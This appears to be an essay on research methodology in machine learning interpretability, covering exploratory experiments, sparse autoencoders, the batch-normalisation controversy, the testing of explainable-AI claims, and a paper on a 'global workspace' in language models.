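Beauchemin and Staley were responding to the philosopher Jutta Schickore, who had complained in 2016 that work on exploratory experiments described them well but didn't explain how they justify scientists' conclusions. Du Fay's letter suggests a partial answer. The support for two electricities came from the wide range of results that the rule covered and from checks such as the ivory ball, and these look much like ordinary tests. Exploration supplied the concept, without which nobody could have thought of those tests. This is a good reason to explore first, but the results still need to be tested.

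### Looking before measuring

Olah and Jermyn, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, made a similar case for mechanistic interpretability in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). They argue that direct observations, such as pictures of what a unit responds to, deserve the same standing as measurements. Most scientists train in mature fields, where the important quantities are well understood. Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether it makes sense to describe a model in terms of features, so habits from mature fields may mislead them. Olah and Jermyn don't object to measurement, but they think that good measurements in a young field tend to develop from direct observation.

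One argument for exploring first is that researchers need to know most of the plausible hypotheses before testing them against each other. A physicist can design an experiment to decide between general relativity and a specific rival because most of the plausible alternatives are already known. A nineteenth-century physicist could have compared two theories of why the Sun shines just as carefully and still chosen a wrong one, because nobody knew about nuclear physics.

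Some invented numbers make the point clearer. Suppose a result is 100 times as probable under hypothesis A as under hypothesis B. If A and B started at 50% each and nothing else was possible, A is now about 99% probable. Now suppose that A and B started at only 1% each, that the other 98% belonged to explanations nobody had thought of, and that the result is on average half as probable under those as under A. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A is now

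0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0001 + 0.98 × 0.5) ≈ 0.02

A has beaten B decisively and is still almost certainly false. The researchers would have done better to look for more hypotheses.

A single number is a poor guide in such a search. Olah and Jermyn cite Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have nearly identical averages, spreads and correlations but look very different on a graph. The first is a loose cloud around a line, the second is a smooth curve, the third is a straight line with one stray point, and the fourth is a vertical stack with one point far to the side.

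Olah and Jermyn say that in some papers on neural networks, researchers define a number, claim that it tracks some interesting property, and then measure it very carefully. Error bars show how precisely the number was measured, not whether it tracks the property. They compare this to cargo-cult science, the physicist Richard Feynman's phrase for work that copies the outward form of science. They use their own work as an example of how summary statistics can mislead.

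That work concerned sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding features. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's list of activations, x, as a sum

f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction in the space of activations, and each f is a strength that can't be negative. There are usually many more directions than numbers in x, but only a few have a strength above zero for any one input. Researchers hope each direction corresponds to one feature. In the standard version, training minimises the squared difference between x and the sum, plus a penalty λ(f₁ + f₂ + …) that keeps most strengths at zero.

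This penalty makes the strengths too small. If a single direction of length one should have strength a, training minimises (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. With a = 3 and λ = 0.4, the autoencoder gives a strength of 2.8. In a post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the site where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work, Jermyn and three colleagues tried replacing each f in the penalty with tanh(f). This function rises from zero and levels off at one, so making a strong feature stronger barely increases the penalty. In the same example, the strength is then about 2.998.

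The usual statistics for judging an autoencoder are its average number of active directions per input and its average squared error. Olah and Jermyn report in a later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread that the tanh penalty improved the trade-off between the two. But when the researchers inspected the features themselves, they found that the statistics had been misleading.

These two statistics can mislead. Suppose every photograph shows a fox or a badger, on grass or on snow, and the network represents the animal and the ground separately. One autoencoder has directions for fox, badger, grass and snow, and reproduces the activations exactly with two active directions per photograph. Another has directions for fox on grass, fox on snow, badger on grass and badger on snow, and reproduces the activations exactly with only one. The second autoencoder scores better, but it has no direction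 for "fox". Someone who looked at the photographs that activate each direction would notice this immediately.

The tanh episode is a single case, so it doesn't prove that looking is more reliable than measuring. One could equally conclude that the team had measured the wrong thing. The same team has also looked for better measurements. The Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuits Updates* for August 2024 included a post on evaluating how interpretable an autoencoder's features are. Olah and Jermyn would presumably approve, since they expect numbers to follow from observation.

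They also suggest why researchers rely so much on summary statistics. A line plot works in almost any science, while showing thousands of features properly may require custom interactive software. Familiar plots are also easier to defend as science. The resulting pressure to use them resembles the pressure from reviewers who demand theory.

### The signal of structure

A scientist who trusts observations without statistics needs some way to tell whether they are real. Olah and Jermyn propose a test they call the signal of structure. An observation passes if it contains structure that must reflect something in the object under study, because neither the measurement nor any other source could have produced it. The observer needn't understand the structure or have predicted it.

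Olah and Jermyn's first example is Robert Hooke's seventeenth-century drawings of cells. A flaw in a microscope lens can distort an image, but it can't produce rows of small chambers. Their second example is DeepDream, a program that repeatedly alters a picture to strengthen a network's response to it, until elaborate shapes appear that weren't in the original. Their third is from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with units that respond to curves at particular angles. The weights connecting these curve detectors form a pattern that Olah and Jermyn consider far too complicated to be noise, although people might disagree about what it means.

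They say such findings count even if the researcher picked them out from hundreds of uninteresting ones. Such selection is normally a serious fault, but it matters much less when a finding is very unlikely to arise by chance. Suppose the positive and negative signs in a group of weights form a recognisable shape. If the signs were like coin tosses, a given pattern of ten would occur about once in 1,024 groups, so a researcher who looked through a thousand groups would expect to find about one. A given pattern of 100 would occur about once in 10³⁰ groups, so a researcher who looked through a million would still be very unlikely to find one. Real weights aren't independent like coin tosses, and the researcher might have been equally impressed by many other shapes. Both make a coincidence more likely, but they would have to make it enormously more likely for the larger pattern to be unremarkable.

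This calculation rules out only chance as a source of structure. Other sources are harder to exclude, and Olah and Jermyn name a case in which their signal fails. A saliency map marks the pixels that most influenced a network's answer. The map can look detailed and meaningful, with a clear outline of a fox, for example, but the outline may come from the fox in the photograph and not from anything the network learned. Olah and Jermyn say that saliency maps need support from some other argument or experiment, not that they are worthless. Researchers have run such experiments.

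The same caution should apply to much of interpretability. When a sparse autoencoder finds a direction that responds to legal documents, the structure could come from the network, from the text researchers fed through it, or from the autoencoder, which is designed to keep few directions active. Under Olah and Jermyn's rule, researchers must consider each source and look for less interesting explanations. The curve-detector weights pass this test more easily than most examples because they are part of the network itself, although people chose which weights to show and how to arrange them.

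Even when nothing else could have produced the structure, the signal shows only that there is something to explain. Hooke, for example, had no idea what cells did. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability has many such obvious patterns still to find, and warn that people can easily fool themselves with qualitative work. Their approach is a good way to choose what to investigate, but it can't establish whether a given account of the curve detectors is correct.

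### Explanation tools as instruments of exploration

A saliency map might suggest a good hypothesis even though it can't confirm one. In *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Zednik and Boelsen (2020) defend this use of tools that engineers built to make models understandable. They focus mainly on what scientists can learn about the world through a model, and describe three ways of using the tools.

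The first task of exploration is to find out what a model has learned to track. Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from medical records, may rely on causes of disease or on incidental patterns, such as which patients doctors test most often. Some tools rank a model's inputs by their importance for an answer. If an unexpected input ranks highly, investigators may have found a regularity that nobody knew about, or a flaw in the data.

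Other tools search for changes to the input that would change the model's output. Zednik and Boelsen imagine using one on Deep Patient and finding that a patient's predicted risk of type 2 diabetes would fall if the patient lost weight and was also free of sleep apnoea. Doctors know that excess weight contributes to diabetes, though many overweight people never develop it. The result might suggest that weight matters mainly in combination with sleep apnoea, which medical researchers could test on patients. Zednik and Boelsen stress that the example is hypothetical and that such inferences are insecure, because the model may be wrong about the world.

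The third use is in cognitive science. If a network performs a task that people or animals also perform, and trains on similar material, its learned procedure may be worth testing as a hypothesis about the brain. Here too the procedure is only a candidate, because a network and a brain could easily solve the same problem in different ways.

Explaining only the model requires a shorter inference. Zednik and Boelsen note that when a tool shows that a higher income would improve the credit score a bank's model gives, it really would, because the model determines the score. Likewise, when the wildlife team removes the colour from a picture and the classifier's answer changes, removing the colour really did change the answer, though this holds only for that picture.

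### Whether interpretability already has a paradigm

Olah and Jermyn's argument depends on interpretability being pre-paradigmatic, which not everyone accepts. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science. In his account, a new field starts without agreed theories or facts. Its researchers then settle on a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards, and use it to solve puzzles in what he called normal science. Anomalies, which are results that don't fit the paradigm, accumulate until the field enters a crisis, in which researchers question its basic assumptions and try alternatives. If an alternative resolves the anomalies better, they gradually adopt it as the new paradigm.

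Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that mechanistic interpretability never went through the first phase because it inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of brain-like networks. It inherited the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many units, and that representations can build on one another. Its methods have similar origins. Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with neurons in 1959, and they switch off parts of a network as neuroscientists do with parts of a brain. The two fields also have similar standards for an interesting result. Neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers later reported a unit that responded to Donald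 Trump.

Sharkey divides the field's history into two "waves", which he treats as small paradigms. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers mostly studied single units. Many people doubted that networks contained interpretable structure, so showing that one did was a contribution. The anomaly that ended this wave was that many units respond to several unrelated things. Researchers in the second wave explained this by superposition and used sparse autoencoders to separate the features. Neuroscientists had described neurons with mixed responses long before, and had also used similar separation methods.

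The second wave now has anomalies of its own. Researchers are looking for features but have no satisfactory definition of one. An autoencoder with too few directions misses features, but with more directions, what looked like a single feature may split into several. A general feature may also stop responding in cases that a more specific one has taken over. The paradigm doesn't explain the geometric relations between features, and attempts to use features for practical tasks have had mixed results. Sharkey thinks the field entered a crisis in 2025, though he says some researchers remain content with the second wave and continue to make progress.

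He tentatively suggests parameter decomposition as a solution, which splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts that each do one job. A feature would then be a property of the input that activates one of these parts. He says the methods aren't yet robust enough to show whether this works in practice.

In a comment below Sharkey's post, Adam Shai agrees with much of it but thinks the inherited paradigm has a deeper problem. Sharkey had blamed the slow progress of computational neuroscience on the difficulty of studying brains. Shai replies that artificial networks are easy to experiment on, yet several years of applying the same approach to them have produced limited results. He takes this as weak evidence that the framework is wrong. The evidence does seem weak, because networks could be hard to understand under any framework, as Lillicrap and Kording suspected. Shai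 also doubts that parameter decomposition is very different from what came before, and he rewrites one of Sharkey's paragraphs about it to show that the same words could describe decomposing activations. Sharkey answers that he never called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, and that it resembles the second wave because it is meant to fix the second wave's anomalies.

Shai suspects that people who call the field pre-paradigmatic often mean only that it has no good paradigm. Another commenter, TsviBT, asks what word they should use instead if Sharkey rejects the term. Their complaint is separate from the claim that the field has no paradigm at all, and it seems more important. It applies, for example, to the assumption that networks represent features as directions. Researchers who find a direction for some property can credit the assumption, but if they find none, they can blame the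 data, the model or the search method, or say that the network doesn't use that property. An assumption that people apply so flexibly may organise a field's work, but it isn't articulated well enough for a single failed search to count against it.

Sharkey says that whether interpretability is pre-paradigmatic depends on perspective. He thinks one could reasonably call it that if one sees it as a branch of machine learning and not of neuroscience. When Shai asks what difference this makes to researchers, Sharkey says it may not make much. He thinks knowing more neuroscience would have saved the field some time, but not a huge amount.

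This objection weakens the term "pre-paradigmatic" more than it weakens the case for exploration. Olah and Jermyn's argument requires that researchers may lack the right concepts, and Sharkey's first anomaly is that nobody can say what a feature is. Neither their argument nor Steinle's account requires a field with no existing concepts. *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* compares the surprises that start formative periods to Kuhn's serious anomalies, which can arise in a field with well-established concepts. Du Fay inherited a concept of electricity and found, by exploring with it, that it had to be divided.

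But Sharkey's history should affect what people explore. When many researchers doubted that networks contained any interpretable structure, a striking picture of it was valuable in itself. Finding one more interpretable direction doesn't help explain why features split in larger autoencoders. Varying the autoencoder's size, training data and sparsity penalty to find out when a feature splits would be exploration in Du Fay's manner, and could teach researchers something about an anomaly they already want to resolve. Researchers who think they have no paradigm may also overlook their inherited assumptions and treat their search for directions as simple observation.

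Shai and Sharkey have a more practical disagreement about how far from current methods to look for new ideas. Shai thinks researchers need a different framework. Sharkey supports some work on distant alternatives, but thinks the next paradigm is at least as likely to come from somewhere close to current methods. Neither has strong evidence, since slow progress in neuroscience is compatible with both views.

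## The view that partial explanations are acceptable if labelled and testable

Shai and Sharkey disagree about where a better framework will come from, and nobody knows when the field will have one. Meanwhile, researchers keep publishing explanations of networks, most of them incomplete. On the third view, these explanations and even guesses are acceptable, as long as researchers say how well supported each one is and what result would count against it.

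### Speculation in the guise of explanation

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt accept that research in a new area often starts from intuitions that nobody can state precisely yet, and they think papers should share these intuitions. They object to "speculation in the guise of explanations". Readers tend to believe a guess when it appears in a scientific paper by people who presumably know the subject.

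Lipton and Steinhardt's examples include Steinhardt's own work. He had written that irrelevant features in high-dimensional data give an attacker more room to construct attacks on a model, but he had run no experiment on whether the number of dimensions mattered. In another paper, he blamed poor estimates of uncertainty on a lack of "coverage", a term he never defined. Looking back, Lipton and Steinhardt say that these intuitions were important to the work and that they had been reluctant to call a core part of their argument speculative. This believable motive suggests why researchers so often leave out the label, even though it would take only one sentence to add.

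They also give examples of good practice. The paper that introduced dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step, compares the method at length to sexual reproduction. But the comparison is in a section headed "Motivation", so readers can ignore it and still accept the experiments. A guide to training networks warns readers that its recommendations come from experience and some mathematics, and tells them to challenge its advice.

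Mathematics can also make a guess look like an established result. Lipton and Steinhardt borrow the word "mathiness" from the economist Paul Romer for writing that mixes formal and informal claims without showing how they are connected. The paper that introduced Adam, a popular training method, included a theorem about convex problems, in which every local minimum of the error is as low as the error can get. The theorem was precise, but training neural networks isn't a convex problem, so the theorem had little to do with Adam's main use. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong, though Adam still performed well in experiments. A useful label therefore has to specify which claims the mathematics supports.

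### Batch normalisation

The best-known example in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* is an explanation of batch normalisation, a technique that Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced in 2015. Training usually processes a small batch of examples at a time. For each unit, batch normalisation takes the values x that the unit produces for the examples in the batch, calculates their mean m and variance v, and replaces each value with

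y = γ(x − m)/√v + β

Training adjusts γ and β along with the other parameters. Suppose γ is 1, β is 0, and a unit produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four photographs. The mean and the variance are both 5, so the new values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the earlier layers change so that the same photographs produce 14, 18, 22 and 26, the new values stay the same.

Networks with this extra step usually trained much faster. Ioffe and Szegedy proposed that each layer has to keep adapting during training because the outputs it receives from earlier layers keep changing. They called this change internal covariate shift and said that batch normalisation helps by reducing it, an explanation that the arithmetic above makes easy to believe.

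Lipton and Steinhardt object that the 2015 paper's key terms were too vague for its claim to be true or false. The paper referred to changes in the distribution of activations but did not specify how to measure them. If "shift" means a change in mean and variance, the normalising step removes it by construction, at least until γ and β change, and no experiment could show otherwise. If it means a change in the whole shape of the distribution, the step might leave much of it in place. Neither definition establishes whether reducing the shift makes training faster, which was the paper's proposed explanation.

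The name caused confusion too. In statistics, covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes while the correct label for each input stays the same. A fox photographed at night, for example, should still be labelled a fox. Ioffe and Szegedy used the term for any change in the distribution of a model's inputs, and by 2018 their paper was Google Scholar's first result for "covariate shift". Lipton and Steinhardt quote a later paper that called it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to train.

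In 2018, Shibani Santurkar and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the explanation that batch normalisation helps training by stabilising the inputs to each layer. They trained three versions of an image classifier, one without batch normalisation, one with it, and one with random noise added after each normalising step. The average and spread of the noise changed at every training step, so the layers in the noisy network received less stable inputs than those in the network without batch normalisation. If the explanation were correct, the noise should have removed the benefit. Instead, the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation and much better than the one without it.

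Santurkar and her colleagues also supplied a definition of internal covariate shift, which the original paper lacked. They measured how much the gradient for one layer changed when the layers before it were updated. By this measure, networks with batch normalisation had as much shift as other networks, and sometimes more.

They proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the error vary more smoothly as the parameters change, so the gradient stays accurate over a longer step. They supported this with measurements during training and proofs for a simplified setting. The noise experiment is evidence against the old explanation but doesn't directly support the new one. Another group argued in the same year that the benefit comes mainly from the larger steps that batch normalisation allows. Both explanations could be right, because a smoother error would make larger steps safe.

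Someone who still believed in internal covariate shift could reply that the added noise was the wrong kind of shift. This reply is hard to refute because the original paper did not specify which kind. Batch normalisation worked equally well whatever people believed about it, as LeCun's history of inventions would suggest. The wrong explanation was more likely to mislead researchers who relied on it to design something new.

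### Exploration presented as confirmation

Herrmann and colleagues see a related fault in most experimental work in machine learning, where they think researchers present exploration as if it were a test. A team typically tries many variants of a new method, keeps the best one and compares it with older methods, often using a statistical test. The earlier trials largely invalidate that test. Researchers can also design the comparison in many different ways. In one study of methods for predicting patients' survival, almost any method, even a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank, depending on which datasets, measures of success and ways of averaging the researchers chose.

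Herrmann and colleagues distinguish exploration meant to develop a method from exploration meant to give insight, and they want more of the second kind. Their examples include early papers on lottery tickets, double descent and grokking, the same three puzzles that Jeffares and van der Schaar think have absorbed too much effort. These opinions are compatible, because the first experiments may have taught people a lot even if many of the later explanations did not. Herrmann and colleagues say, however, that reviewers of insight-oriented papers often ask for a theoretical justification or a better score on some application, so researchers have a reason to present exploration as something else.

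*On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, by Lange and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, describes what a real test of a method would involve. Researchers start with a precise hypothesis about existing methods, such as that one is on average twice as fast as another. They define their terms, choose the range of datasets and write down the whole plan before they begin, ideally in a public register. They should also know the competing methods about equally well and have no reason to favour one. A statistical test alone doesn't make a study confirmatory.

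By this standard, a paper that introduces a method can rarely confirm that the method works. The inventors have little earlier evidence to help them plan a test. They know their own method better than the alternatives and probably want it to outperform them. They may also have developed it on the datasets they use to evaluate it, or at least known what those datasets were like.

Lange and colleagues surveyed 115 articles from two biostatistics journals. Each article included experiments on methods, but none described any part of its research as exploratory or confirmatory, and only one stated its hypotheses explicitly. In 106 of the articles, researchers evaluated a method they had proposed in the same article. Many articles reported results "as expected" without having stated the expectation. Lange and colleagues call a finding pseudo-confirmatory if researchers present it as confirmed when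 it isn't, and suspect that such findings are fairly common.

The survey is strong evidence that researchers don't label their work, but weaker evidence about how much of the work is exploratory. People can test a hypothesis without using the word, and Lange and colleagues admit that they can't be certain. The figures also may not apply to deep learning, because both journals ask for new methods and most of the articles used only simulated data.

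The hypothesis for a confirmatory test can come from a theory or from exploratory work. Lange and colleagues mention a study of 350,757 coin flips in which the researchers took from physics the prediction that a coin tends to land on the side it started on, and fixed almost every detail of the experiment in advance. Large clinical trials are also confirmatory, but doctors sometimes run them without a strong theory of why a drug should work, using a hypothesis from earlier, more exploratory trials. This may be the best argument for the third view, because it shows that a field can test its explanations properly before it has a theory.

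The comparison with medicine has a weakness. Doctors can describe the population of patients that a trial's results should apply to, but Herrmann and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for datasets, so researchers may learn little about a twenty-first dataset even from a carefully planned test on twenty. They settle for "rough" confirmatory research, in which researchers state their hypotheses and fix as much of the design as they can. Some of them had tried this in a comparison of methods for predicting cancer survival, and still had to make several choices along the way. A follow-up study found that such choices could change the results considerably. Supporters of theory have a good point here, because researchers might be able to use a theory to predict which datasets should behave alike.

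### Evidence that rules out rivals

A correct prediction can be weak support for an explanation if competing explanations predicted the same thing. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, make this point central to their account of explainable AI, the family of tools that includes saliency maps. They argue that an explanation based on such a tool is scientific only if researchers can test it.

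Boge and Mosig compare untested explanations to the "just so stories" that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised in evolutionary biology. A biologist with enough imagination can invent a use for any trait. Boge and Mosig want researchers to test each explanation by natural selection separately, as biologists have managed to do in some cases. They don't conclude that such explanations are unscientific.

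Their account of testing comes from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach. When Robert Brown saw pollen grains jittering in water, one possible explanation was that living matter contains a vital force. He then saw the same motion in inanimate material. If that material had stayed still, the vital-force explanation would have accounted for it, so the motion counted strongly against that explanation.

Schupbach measures how well a hypothesis H explains a result E as

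[P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

where every probability takes the earlier evidence into account. The measure is 1 if H explains the result perfectly, 0 if H is irrelevant to it, and −1 if H would perfectly explain the opposite result. A new result rules out a rival under three conditions. Both hypotheses must explain the earlier evidence. They must also compete, so that accepting one at least removes the other's power to explain the new result. Finally, one must explain the result almost perfectly, while the other explains its absence almost perfectly.

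For the fox-and-badger classifier, suppose that the main cause of the night failures is either missing colour or darkness, that the two are equally probable at first, and that each hypothesis, if true, makes its predicted result 95% likely. The team removes the colour from daytime pictures and the score falls, as the colour hypothesis predicts. The probability of that hypothesis is now 0.95. It would have been 0.05 if the score hadn't fallen. The hypothesis therefore has an explanatory power of (0.95 − 0.05)/(0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9. Darkness would have explained the opposite result equally well.

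A third possibility is that the network fails on any edited picture. This also predicts that the score will fall when the team removes the colour. If all three hypotheses start out equally probable, that fall leaves colour and editing at about 49% each and darkness below 3%. But the team also darkened some pictures without removing their colour, and the score stayed near 95. The darkness and editing hypotheses had both predicted a drop, so this second result raises the colour hypothesis to about 95%. The darkening test therefore also counts against the editing hypothesis, which the team may never have considered.

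Grain and missing colour can both cause errors, so they don't compete in the way the method requires, and the team would have to test grain separately by adding it to some pictures. The method also can't eliminate an explanation that fits all the results but that nobody has thought of, a problem Olah and Jermyn also raise in their argument for exploration. Boge and Mosig prefer gradual changes in probability to Popper's outright falsification, partly because any threshold for declaring a hypothesis false is arbitrary. Their preference seems sensible, although the 95% figures in the example are also a matter of judgement.

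### The model and the world

Boge and Mosig, like Zednik and Boelsen, distinguish explaining a model from using it to explain the world. They consider both aims legitimate but think researchers need to be clear about which one they are pursuing. They also distinguish what a model has learned from how it works. In one set of studies, physicists gave a network extra quantities calculated from physical laws, and its performance hardly improved. When physicists removed the same kind of information from the data, performance fell sharply. The network had evidently been using that information already, but the experiments did not show how the network stored or processed it.

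Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to recognise images of tumour tissue and used maps to highlight the regions that most influenced its answers. They supposed that these regions were tumours, but the network might have been responding to bright pixels, and looking at the same images again couldn't show which explanation was right. So they compared the maps with the results of staining the tissue, a separate way of locating tumours, and the two were consistent. Boge and Mosig note that this experiment on real tissue supported an explanation of the model, not of cancer.

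They are stricter about a network that identifies tumours with a particular genetic defect. Its maps highlighted regions containing mucus, which medical researchers had already linked to the defect. This agreement doesn't test the known mechanism, because the researchers used that mechanism to interpret the maps.

Boge and Mosig's main example of explaining the world comes from pharmacology. Feldmann and colleagues trained models to predict which chemical compounds act on two particular proteins instead of just one. They used Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction by comparing predictions with and without it. In several compounds that act on both proteins, the features that contributed most to the prediction formed the structure of caffeine. This suggested that the caffeine structure makes compounds act on both. A literature search turned up an earlier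 study in which a different group of molecules with this structure also acted on both proteins. Boge and Mosig say the only reasonable explanation left was a real connection between the structure and acting on both proteins.

That conclusion seems too strong. A few compounds in the data contained the caffeine structure but were recorded as acting on only one of the two proteins, and the models got nearly all of these wrong. Those errors are good evidence that the models relied on the caffeine structure. But they also suggest that the structure isn't enough to make a compound act on both proteins, which weakens the explanation of the chemistry. Searching the literature after forming a hypothesis is also a weaker test than a new experiment. Boge and Mosig themselves describe a better test, in which a varied group of compounds that contain the structure is compared with a varied group that don't.

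### A global workspace in a language model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), published by Anthropic, shows how these rules apply to recent, ambitious work. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models contain a small set of internal representations with a special role in reasoning. They compare this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think underlies conscious thought.

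A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal activations that make the model ready to say a particular token, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the list of activations at layer ℓ, and h(final) is the list at the last layer. The derivative measures how a small change in h(ℓ) would affect h(final), both at the same place in the text and at later places. It is averaged over a thousand texts so that J would reflect the model's general readiness to output a token rather than the token's use in a single context. Multiplying a layer's activations by J and then applying the model's output step gives a ranked list of tokens.

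Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It assigns each token in the model's vocabulary a direction in activation space. The J-space consists of all sums of only a few of these directions, with no negative coefficients. A sparse autoencoder produces similar sums, but it has to learn its directions instead of having one for each token.

Some of the paper's claims are observations. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the J-lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the reply. In roughly the first third of the layers, its lists were mostly unreadable. A natural hypothesis about "halfway" and "done" is that the model was keeping track of its progress. However, the J-lens returns a list of tokens for any activations, so a sensible list is only weak evidence that the model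 uses the words on it.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses its J-space representations. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes one experiment in which the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced the J-space representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When questioned, the model answered that the passage was in French, gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for "hello", and named the franc instead of the peseta as the old currency. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

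This experiment distinguishes well between rival explanations. If the swap had only made the model more likely to say "French", that would explain the first answer but not "Bonjour" or the franc. If it had damaged the model generally, the model's Spanish should have got worse. The hypothesis that the model uses this representation for some tasks but not others explains all the results.

Removing the most active J-space representations left most basic abilities intact but impaired tasks that need flexible reasoning. This supports the hypothesis only to the extent that equally large changes elsewhere harm the same tasks less, since difficult tasks may simply be easier to disrupt.

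A bolder prediction was that if the model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, then training that changes what it would say should also change how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in conversations without interruptions, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. The prediction could easily have failed, because the model might have learned only to talk about ethics. Removing the new representations from the J-space largely reversed the improvement, which counts against the possibility that the training worked by some route outside the J-space.

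The comparison with the brain borrows from global workspace theory, which began with Bernard Baars in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work largely separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can access. Gurnee and colleagues took five properties of conscious information from this work. People can report it, control it deliberately, reason with it and use it flexibly, and it makes up only a small part of what the brain processes.

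The first property can't count as evidence for a workspace in the model, because the J-lens selects representations that the model can report. This is like testing the colour hypothesis on the pictures that suggested it. The other properties are stronger evidence, because reportable representations might have turned out to play no part in reasoning. But a system can have these properties for different reasons than the brain does. To show that global workspace theory explains the model, researchers would have to test something that the theory predicts and its competitors don't.

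Gurnee and colleagues qualify their claims carefully in the text. They don't claim that the model has the whole structure the theory attributes to the brain, they take no position on subjective experience, and they describe the J-lens as approximate and incomplete. The titles are less cautious. In the paper's title, the representations "form a global workspace", and the company called its summary for general readers *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Lipton and Steinhardt warn about technical terms with suggestive everyday meanings, such as "thought vectors", because they bring in associations that nobody has argued for. "J-space" is a good name by this standard, and "workspace" is a riskier one. The history of internal covariate shift suggests that later papers may repeat "workspace" without the qualifications.

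But borrowing a theory gave critics something definite to test. Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. The two call the finding a landmark in consciousness research but say it still lacks a full demonstration of "ignition". In the brain, ignition occurs when a stimulus crosses a threshold and activity suddenly spreads and sustains itself, instead of rising smoothly as the stimulus gets stronger. They propose showing a model the same image at different levels of contrast. If ignition occurs, the J-space should switch on abruptly, while earlier layers respond gradually.

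Dehaene and colleagues also note that the J-space seems to hold about 25 concepts at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory. Partly in response to such questions, Gurnee and colleagues revised their paper and added further analyses. When the evidence was ambiguous, early layers represented the ambiguity, but the J-space in later layers quickly settled on one possibility. The 25 concepts formed only about six coherent ideas. When the model had to maintain a concept while doing arithmetic, its performance fell moderately. Dehaene and colleagues take these results as signs of limited capacity, but they don't know whether the limits resemble human ones. The later layers might also settle on one possibility only because the model has to choose a single next token.

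None of these commentators is neutral in Lange and colleagues' sense, because Anthropic chose them and Dehaene and Naccache have a stake in their own theory. Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, provided more independent evidence by replicating some of the findings on a model whose weights are public. Those findings therefore don't depend on Anthropic's models or staff.

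Dehaene and Naccache regard the lack of sustained recurrent activity as a key difference between the model and the brain. In the brain, signals keep circulating and hold information in the workspace, while Gurnee and colleagues describe a broadcast in a single pass through the model's layers. If a global workspace requires recurrence, the J-space isn't one, however much it contributes to reasoning. If it doesn't, global workspace theory needs a more general statement, which researchers would have to decide on before they could use the model to test the theory.

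## Whether an incomplete explanation gives understanding

Gurnee and colleagues called their account of the J-space incomplete, and nearly every explanation of a network has gaps. Whether anyone can understand a network from an incomplete explanation depends partly on what understanding is. Philosophers of science disagree about that, mostly for reasons unrelated to machine learning.

Boge and Mosig give an example from naval medicine. In the eighteenth century, the surgeon James Lind showed that lemons protected sailors from scurvy, and the British navy later issued a daily ration. But for more than a century the remedy kept failing, and nobody knew why. People had boiled the juice or stored it in copper, which ruined it, or had replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Nobody could explain why guinea pigs got scurvy when most animals didn't, either. Scientists could explain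 both only after chemists identified vitamin C in the 1930s, and manufacturers could then produce it cheaply.

Lind could explain why a particular sailor stayed healthy, and he had tested the explanation. But he didn't know what in lemons helped, so he couldn't have predicted that boiled juice would fail. He seems to have understood something about preventing scurvy, though less than a modern doctor does.

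### Sketches and complete mechanisms

Later research supplied a mechanism by showing that the body needs vitamin C to make collagen, a protein that holds tissue together. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers want explanations of this kind. A mechanism here is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce a phenomenon.

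In 2000, the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver introduced the term "mechanism sketch" for a description that leaves gaps in the chain of parts and activities. Craver later warned that words like "encode" and "process" can hide these gaps. Saying that a brain region "encodes" something sounds like a finished explanation, but it doesn't describe how the region does it. Papers on neural networks often use both words. Craver thought a complete description would include everything relevant to the phenomenon, and that scientists rarely if ever had one.

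Craver also distinguished how-possibly explanations, which describe parts that could produce the phenomenon, from how-actually explanations, which describe the parts that actually produce it. Many explanations fall in between, with some supporting evidence but not enough to settle whether they are correct.

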